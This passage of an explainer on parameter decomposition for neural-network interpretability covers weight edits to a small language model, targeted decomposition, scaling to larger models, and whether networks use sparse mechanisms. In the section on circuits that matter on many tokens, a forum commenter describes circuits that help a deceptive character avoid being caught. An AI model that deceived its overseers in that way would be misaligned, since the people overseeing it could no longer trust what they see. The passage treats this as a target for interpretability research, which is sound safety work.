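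Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe their explanations as incomplete. The edges hold only near the activations of one prompt, and they underestimate influence that passes through a nearly saturated softmax, as APD's attributions did. A full explanation would describe how subcomponents combine at each nonlinear step. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that, in the MLP blocks, these combinations are simpler than they could have been.

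### Rewriting an emoticon

Editing is a more practical test. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't simply change what follows a colon, because colons have many other uses. But six subcomponents of layer 2's MLP output matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere.

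They chose one of the six and replaced its write direction u with the direction that raises the score of "o":

W′ = W − (u + αû_o)vᵀ.

Here û_o is the "o" direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. This subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so the edit needs the minus sign to raise the probability of "o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank matrix and adds it to the original weights. The LoRAs learned to predict "o" at the right places while keeping the model's other predictions unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all other tokens in a general sample, then compared these effects with the probability of "o".

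| Comparison | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit does worse in three of the four comparisons. It was the first editing technique the researchers tried, and they think a write direction that avoids disturbing layer 3 might do better. But they also say the example is "cherry picked", because they looked for a task with a few dedicated subcomponents.

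The test also counts a token as an emoticon only if the chosen subcomponent is causally important there, so it doesn't measure whether the edit works on emoticons that the other five subcomponents handle. The test does show that a researcher can infer a subcomponent's role from examples and predict the effect of changing it.

### Suppressing German

A later Goodfire case study, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, removed the same model's ability to predict German, using the same decomposition. Training changed only one number, the scale of a subcomponent in layer 3's value matrix whose automatically generated label mentioned only German. The best solution made this number negative, so the subcomponent wrote the opposite of its usual signal.

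About four German tokens were enough to reduce German predictions to chance while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRAs needed 32. The case study notes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because making the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text.

The training objective protected only English, which was a mistake in the set-up. With 2,048 German tokens, the LoRAs also damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian, even when they could change only the matrix that contains the German subcomponent. The one-number edit barely affected French and Spanish but damaged Italian, and closer inspection showed that the subcomponent was not purely German.

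An earlier attempt had rescaled 16 subcomponents and often damaged the other languages too. The researcher then read the subcomponents' labels, saw that most referred to foreign languages in general, and kept only the German subcomponent. The decomposition helped the researcher diagnose and fix a bad edit, and doing this would be harder with a LoRA. A LoRA trained to protect the other languages might have avoided the damage, but the case study doesn't include one.

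### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Both edits needed only one subcomponent, but finding it required decomposing the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) to avoid most of this work. The researcher chooses some target inputs, and the method decomposes only what the model uses on them.

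Training on the target inputs alone wouldn't be enough, because a few inputs don't fully determine the subcomponents. Suppose we decompose the pentagon network using inputs that contain only feature 2. The entries that multiply the other four features can take any values, because those features are always zero. Removing a subcomponent may then unpredictably change how the network handles the other features.

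tPD therefore trains on ordinary text alongside the target inputs. It writes each matrix as

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ(W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ),

where the second term is a catch-all part that contains everything the subcomponents leave out. On target inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all part, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all part always stays whole. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of input but never to the catch-all part. Mechanisms that the target inputs don't use therefore move into the catch-all part, and the subcomponents learn to stay inactive on unrelated text.

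The largest test targeted CSS, the language of web stylesheets, in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. tPD found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7 per cent as much computation. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested, and on English it tended to repeat "the".

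Removing the original model's ability to predict CSS is harder, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents also help with other text. But some are very specific. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, and another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing one of these worsened predictions on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

To check reproducibility, Vigouroux and Sharkey used two prompts from Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing the model twice with different random seeds produced closely matching subcomponents, especially in their read directions. They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt decompositions.

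The agreement is better than VPD achieved between full decompositions, but two three-word prompts are a far easier target. The same prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. tPD may merge two subcomponents if they always act together on the target inputs, so the parts it finds depend on which inputs the researcher chooses.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, excluding embeddings, and found 248 subcomponents for the same two prompts. They could erase either completion by removing the subcomponents specific to "np" or "pd", with almost no effect on other text. They also exchanged the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents and adjusted their sizes. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Predictions on most other text barely changed, including where "np" or "pd" was the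 right answer for another reason.

tPD doesn't train for the exchange, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so the exchange is stronger evidence than the deletion. But they acknowledge that short memorized phrases are an easy case.

Redundancy makes it hard to delete knowledge completely. If two mechanisms can each produce the answer, tPD may keep one and leave the other in the catch-all part. Even an adversary can't reveal the omission, because removing the second mechanism makes no difference while the first remains. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in either of two attention layers, and tPD missed many of the subcomponents involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition.

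### Larger models

Cao and colleagues got poor results from VPD on single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B while testing their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). These results suggest that parameter decomposition is not yet ready for models that people care about, although VPD's developers called it more or less ready in the forum post that announced VPD.

In ASPD, the feature that switches on a rank-one component must also help reconstruct the residual stream, which ties every component to something the model represents. In the editing test on Qwen-3-8B, deleting the components that most affected a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random ones. But only about 5 per cent of the total change was in the chosen feature, so even ASPD's edits were far from precise.

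Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They used these to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", starting from Wang and colleagues' map of attention heads. They linked components by combining how strongly one writes when the next is active with how well its write direction matches the next one's read direction.

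The resulting account adds detail inside the heads:

1. A head in layer 3 makes the second "John" attend to the first and writes a signal that the name is a repeat.
2. A head in layer 4 marks "went" as a word that follows a name like John. A head in layer 5 then makes the second "John" attend to "went" and writes another signal of repetition.
3. A head in layer 8 uses both signals at the second "John" and passes the result to the end of the sentence.
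4. Heads in layers 9 and 11 use that result to decide how much to attend to "Mary".

Deleting one query component and one key component from the layer 8 head greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". This supports the third step, although the experiment measured attention and not the model's answer.

The last step is still only partly explained. In the name-copying head they examined, Cao and colleagues found that the main components make women's names more likely and men's less likely, but they found no component specific to "Mary". This helps explain the choice between Mary and John, but it couldn't explain a choice between Mary and Anna.

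In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with an even larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but again decomposed only one matrix. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit that connects to only some of the inputs and outputs. The method doesn't train a network to predict which units an input needs, and it used less than 1 per cent as much data as the transcoders and VPD variants it matched in accuracy.

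For a given task, they rank the units by a gradient-based score, keep the highest-scoring ones and replace the others with their average activations. Their circuits preserved the same share of task performance with fewer connections than the other methods' circuits. Counting connections favours their method, because the units of a transcoder or of VPD usually connect to every input and output. They replace all the unselected units at once, without searching for damaging combinations. The 14-part bracket graph passed a similar test.

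Yan and colleagues also replaced every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, but the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. They had to retrain the non-zero entries to lower it to 3.44. The retrained units no longer come from the original weights alone, so we can't assume they describe how the original model works.

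## Whether networks use only a few mechanisms at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey could delete the completion "np" with little side effect because the model hardly uses the relevant subcomponents on other text. Parameter decomposition assumes that the network uses most mechanisms on only a few inputs. It requires S(x), the set of components that the network needs on input x, to be small compared with the full set and to differ between inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Otherwise, they argue, nobody could separate a network into functional units.

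Weights can be idle in at least two ways. A matrix contributes nothing when the directions it reads from are orthogonal to the current activations. And if a ReLU neuron stays at zero, the input it receives from earlier weights has no effect.

### When everything is always on

In their interview, Filan asked Sharkey whether the method might return a network's layers as its components. Sharkey replied that it depends on the inputs. Suppose a network has three layers and every ReLU is above zero on every input. Each layer then just multiplies by a matrix, so the network consists of three matrices, which we could multiply into one. If instead half of the inputs use one half of the neurons and the rest use the other half, we can split each layer in two and get six components, of which each input needs only three.

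The matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows why the first case can't be solved. We can split the matrix by columns, so that each piece reads one of the two input numbers, or into one piece that reads their sum and another that reads their difference. The table gives what each piece writes.

| Input | Column pieces | Sum and difference pieces |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 3) and (1, 2) | (6, 6) and (1, −1) |
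| (3, 0) | (6, 3) and (0, 0) | (4.5, 4.5) and (1.5, −1.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

If both numbers are almost always non-zero, as in the first row, both splits need two pieces and the importance penalty favours neither. If only one number is non-zero at a time, the column split needs one piece and the other split still needs two, so the penalty favours the column split, even though the matrix is the same.

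The same holds for any invertible matrix W with n rows. For any basis b₁, …, bₙ, we can write W = Σ (Wbᵢ)cᵢᵀ, where cᵢ·x is the amount of bᵢ in x. A dense input contains some of every bᵢ, so all n pieces are needed whichever basis we choose.

Unusual inputs can sometimes help distinguish mechanisms that are normally used together. Filan suggested that a mechanic could tell a car's speedometer from its steering wheel by running the car on a treadmill, where only the speedometer matters. In a neural network, however, unusual inputs may also produce internal states that never occur in ordinary use.

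### Sparse and dense computation in language models

The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed seems to use only a few mechanisms at a time, since it needs about 2 per cent of its live subcomponents per token. But the importance penalty favours using fewer subcomponents, so the low count is partly a product of the training objective. With only the subcomponents needed for each token, the model predicts text about as well as the original did 12 per cent of the way through training.

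In toy experiments, SPD could report dense computation, as it did for the output matrix of the 50-neuron network, but it broke the same matrix into sparse-looking parts when the penalty was too strong. The language model's lost performance could come from a similar mistake, or from many small contributions that no short list can include. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that importance is a matter of degree. They suggest training a function that predicts how accurate a description must be before each subcomponent belongs in it. We could then choose between a short, rough account of how the network processes an input and a longer, more exact one.

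Other evidence for sparse use doesn't depend on an importance penalty. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. However, in *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network with a limited number of neurons to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The network learned dense circuits even though the inputs were sparse, so sparse inputs don't guarantee a sparse computation.

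Even sparse autoencoders repeatedly learn features that are active on a large share of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several that recur in GPT-2 small however the autoencoder is trained. One is active on about 40 per cent of tokens and grows stronger later in the text, and another is active on about 35 per cent and grows stronger towards the beginning.

These dense features seem to reflect signals in the model rather than artefacts of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They removed the subspace that the dense features span and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features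 did not have this effect.

Some of the dense features track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others raise or lower the probability of all tokens that start with a certain letter, or help set how uncertain the prediction is. It makes sense for a model to use such information almost everywhere. In middle layers, Sun and colleagues also found directions whose meaning seems to change with the text. One direction distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model along such directions and asked another language model which idea the continuation matched. For the pairs of features that worked best, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent with examples from other texts. A weight component that writes to such a direction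 might be in use on most text without a fixed topic, which would make it hard to label from examples.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features in a model with two billion weights. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that even the real dense features may point in the wrong directions, because they occur together so often that a mixture of the true directions reconstructs the activations equally well. The two-by-two matrix had the same problem.

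VPD's result on one matrix of the same model is harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues measured how often both components in a pair were active on tokens where at least one was. The average was 44 per cent for VPD and 3 per cent for their own method, ASPD. VPD's high overlap could mean that the matrix uses many mechanisms at a time, but its components also scored at chance on interpretability, so it is more likely that the decomposition failed. ASPD's low figure doesn't prove that the matrix uses only a few mechanisms at a time, because ASPD fixes the average number of active components in advance.

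### Circuits that matter on many tokens

A commenter on the forum post that announced VPD argued that the circuits most worth finding are probably useful on many tokens. The commenter's examples were circuits that help a deceptive character avoid being caught or that steer a story towards a chosen outcome. These might be active on one token in 10,000 in pretraining, but much more often after later training if they drove dangerous deception.

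One of the developers answered that VPD can find parts that are in use almost all the time, citing the query and key pair behind attention to recent tokens. The developer conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were used at every position. If the circuits are sometimes unused, separating them should lower the training loss, unless they are always unused at the same positions. It was uncertain whether the optimization would succeed in practice.

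The attention pair is a limited answer, because each of its two matrices has only one nearly constant subcomponent and the others are mostly idle. To see how much the penalty helps when two frequent circuits share a matrix, suppose each circuit has rank one and is active on a fraction f of tokens, independently of the other. The correct split needs an average of 2f subcomponents per token. If each subcomponent mixes the two circuits, the model needs both subcomponents whenever either circuit is active, for an average of 2(2f − f²) per token.

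| Share of tokens, f | Correct split | Mixed split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

The developer is right that the correct split always has a smaller penalty, but when a circuit is used 99 per cent of the time, the difference is so small that errors elsewhere in the training loss could easily outweigh it. A circuit used on one token in 10,000 should not cause this problem. The objection therefore applies mainly to circuits that later training makes almost always active. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing only the change in weights from fine-tuning, which might help with these circuits because it would leave out everything the model already did.

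### Why few and rank-one does not mean simple

Even when a decomposition needs only a few rank-one pieces per input, each piece may contain several mechanisms. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that stores many circuits and runs exactly one on each input. The data pass back and forth between two blocks of neurons, and a code in the input silences all the other blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide.

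We can see the difficulty by treating each block as a single neuron. Eight origin neurons and eight target neurons have 64 connections between them, and each connection is one circuit. When the network uses the circuit from origin 3 to target 5, the other origins are zero and a large negative bias keeps the other targets at zero.

The eight connections that start at origin 3 form one column of the weight matrix. A column is a rank-one matrix because it reads from one neuron and writes a fixed pattern. We can therefore split the whole matrix into eight columns, and each input needs only one of them. Each input also needs only one piece if we split the matrix into its 64 separate connections. The importance penalty is the same in both cases, and we can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, so nothing discourages a decomposition in which every piece combines eight mechanisms.

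VPD's frequency penalty is meant to break this tie. If a batch uses each of the eight circuits in a column on 1,000 tokens, the column adds 8,000 × log₂ 8,001, or about 103,700, to the penalty's sum. The eight separate connections add 8 × 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 79,700, so separating them reduces the penalty by 23 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting this penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each perform too many functions.

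The penalty per use also rises with how often a subcomponent is used. In the training batches of 32,768 tokens, the combined importance and frequency penalties per use are about 2.4 times as large for a subcomponent needed on every token as for one needed on one token in a thousand. This further encourages splitting mechanisms that are truly general, and only the reconstruction losses counteract it.

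The description-length argument for the logarithm depends on the strong assumption that a small error in any subcomponent does the same damage wherever that subcomponent is needed. A real network may tolerate large errors in some subcomponents that are often needed and almost no error in some that are rarely needed.

Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity in other ways. Filan pointed out that an identity matrix and a complicated rotation and rescaling count as equally simple if they have the same rank. Sharkey said the developers were "not fully happy" with adding up ranks, though they thought it reasonable. Rank also doesn't measure what happens at the neurons. For example, two rank-one matrices can produce a curve with ten bends if one sends a single number to ten ReLU neurons with different thresholds and the other adds up their outputs.

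Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the whole computation, including its nonlinear steps, and acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for this. Dividing a network into smaller parts may not make each part easy to describe either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that only 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse transformer's weights had a single short description of their use.

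### Putting the pieces back together

A mechanism that crosses layers, or has a rank above one, consists of several subcomponents that someone must group. Bushnaq and colleagues choose groups that minimize

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is needed, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as needed if any member has an importance above 0.01. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random among the cheapest merges to avoid getting stuck. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point at which merging stopped shortening the description.

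As in APD's description length, α determines how often two parts must be active together before merging them shortens the description. With 10,000 groups and two equally common subcomponents, merging shortens it only if α is below 6.6 when each is active half the times the other is, or below 60 when each is active 90 per cent of the times the other is. Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret most subcomponents without grouping them, so they did not prioritise tuning α.

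A more basic problem is that the algorithm counts only coincidences at the same token, so it can't detect that the query subcomponent that matters at "is" belongs with its key partner at "it". It can also merge unrelated parts simply because both are always on. The query and key subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens must coincide on at least 96.5 per cent of tokens, so almost any setting would merge them. These two do work together, but the algorithm would be just as likely to merge either one with an unrelated part that was on equally often.

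Grouping subcomponents after training also makes VPD's adversarial test stricter than necessary. If two unneeded subcomponents belong to one mechanism, we only need to be able to weaken them together, but the adversary can weaken them separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice. They suggest grouping during training, so that the test could treat each group as a unit.

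### Networks without separate mechanisms

Some networks may have no mechanisms of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the question open for networks outside toy settings, and Sharkey had doubts even about toy networks. The designers of a toy network call one explanation of it the true one, but perhaps only because the alternatives use more parts or more complicated ones. If so, a decomposition is a good summary of a network rather than a discovery of its parts, and two different summaries could be equally good. That could explain the low similarity between VPD runs, but so could poor optimization.

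A summary can still be useful if it correctly predicts what an edit will do, as one did for the exchange of "np" and "pd". But the successful edits so far involve particular phrases, emoticons and languages, each of which is absent from most text. The dense features in Gemma and GPT-2 suggest that a language model combines many such specialized parts with a smaller core that is active on almost all text. If so, parameter decomposition could separate the specialized parts but leave much of the core as a single block, with no reason to prefer one way of dividing it over another.
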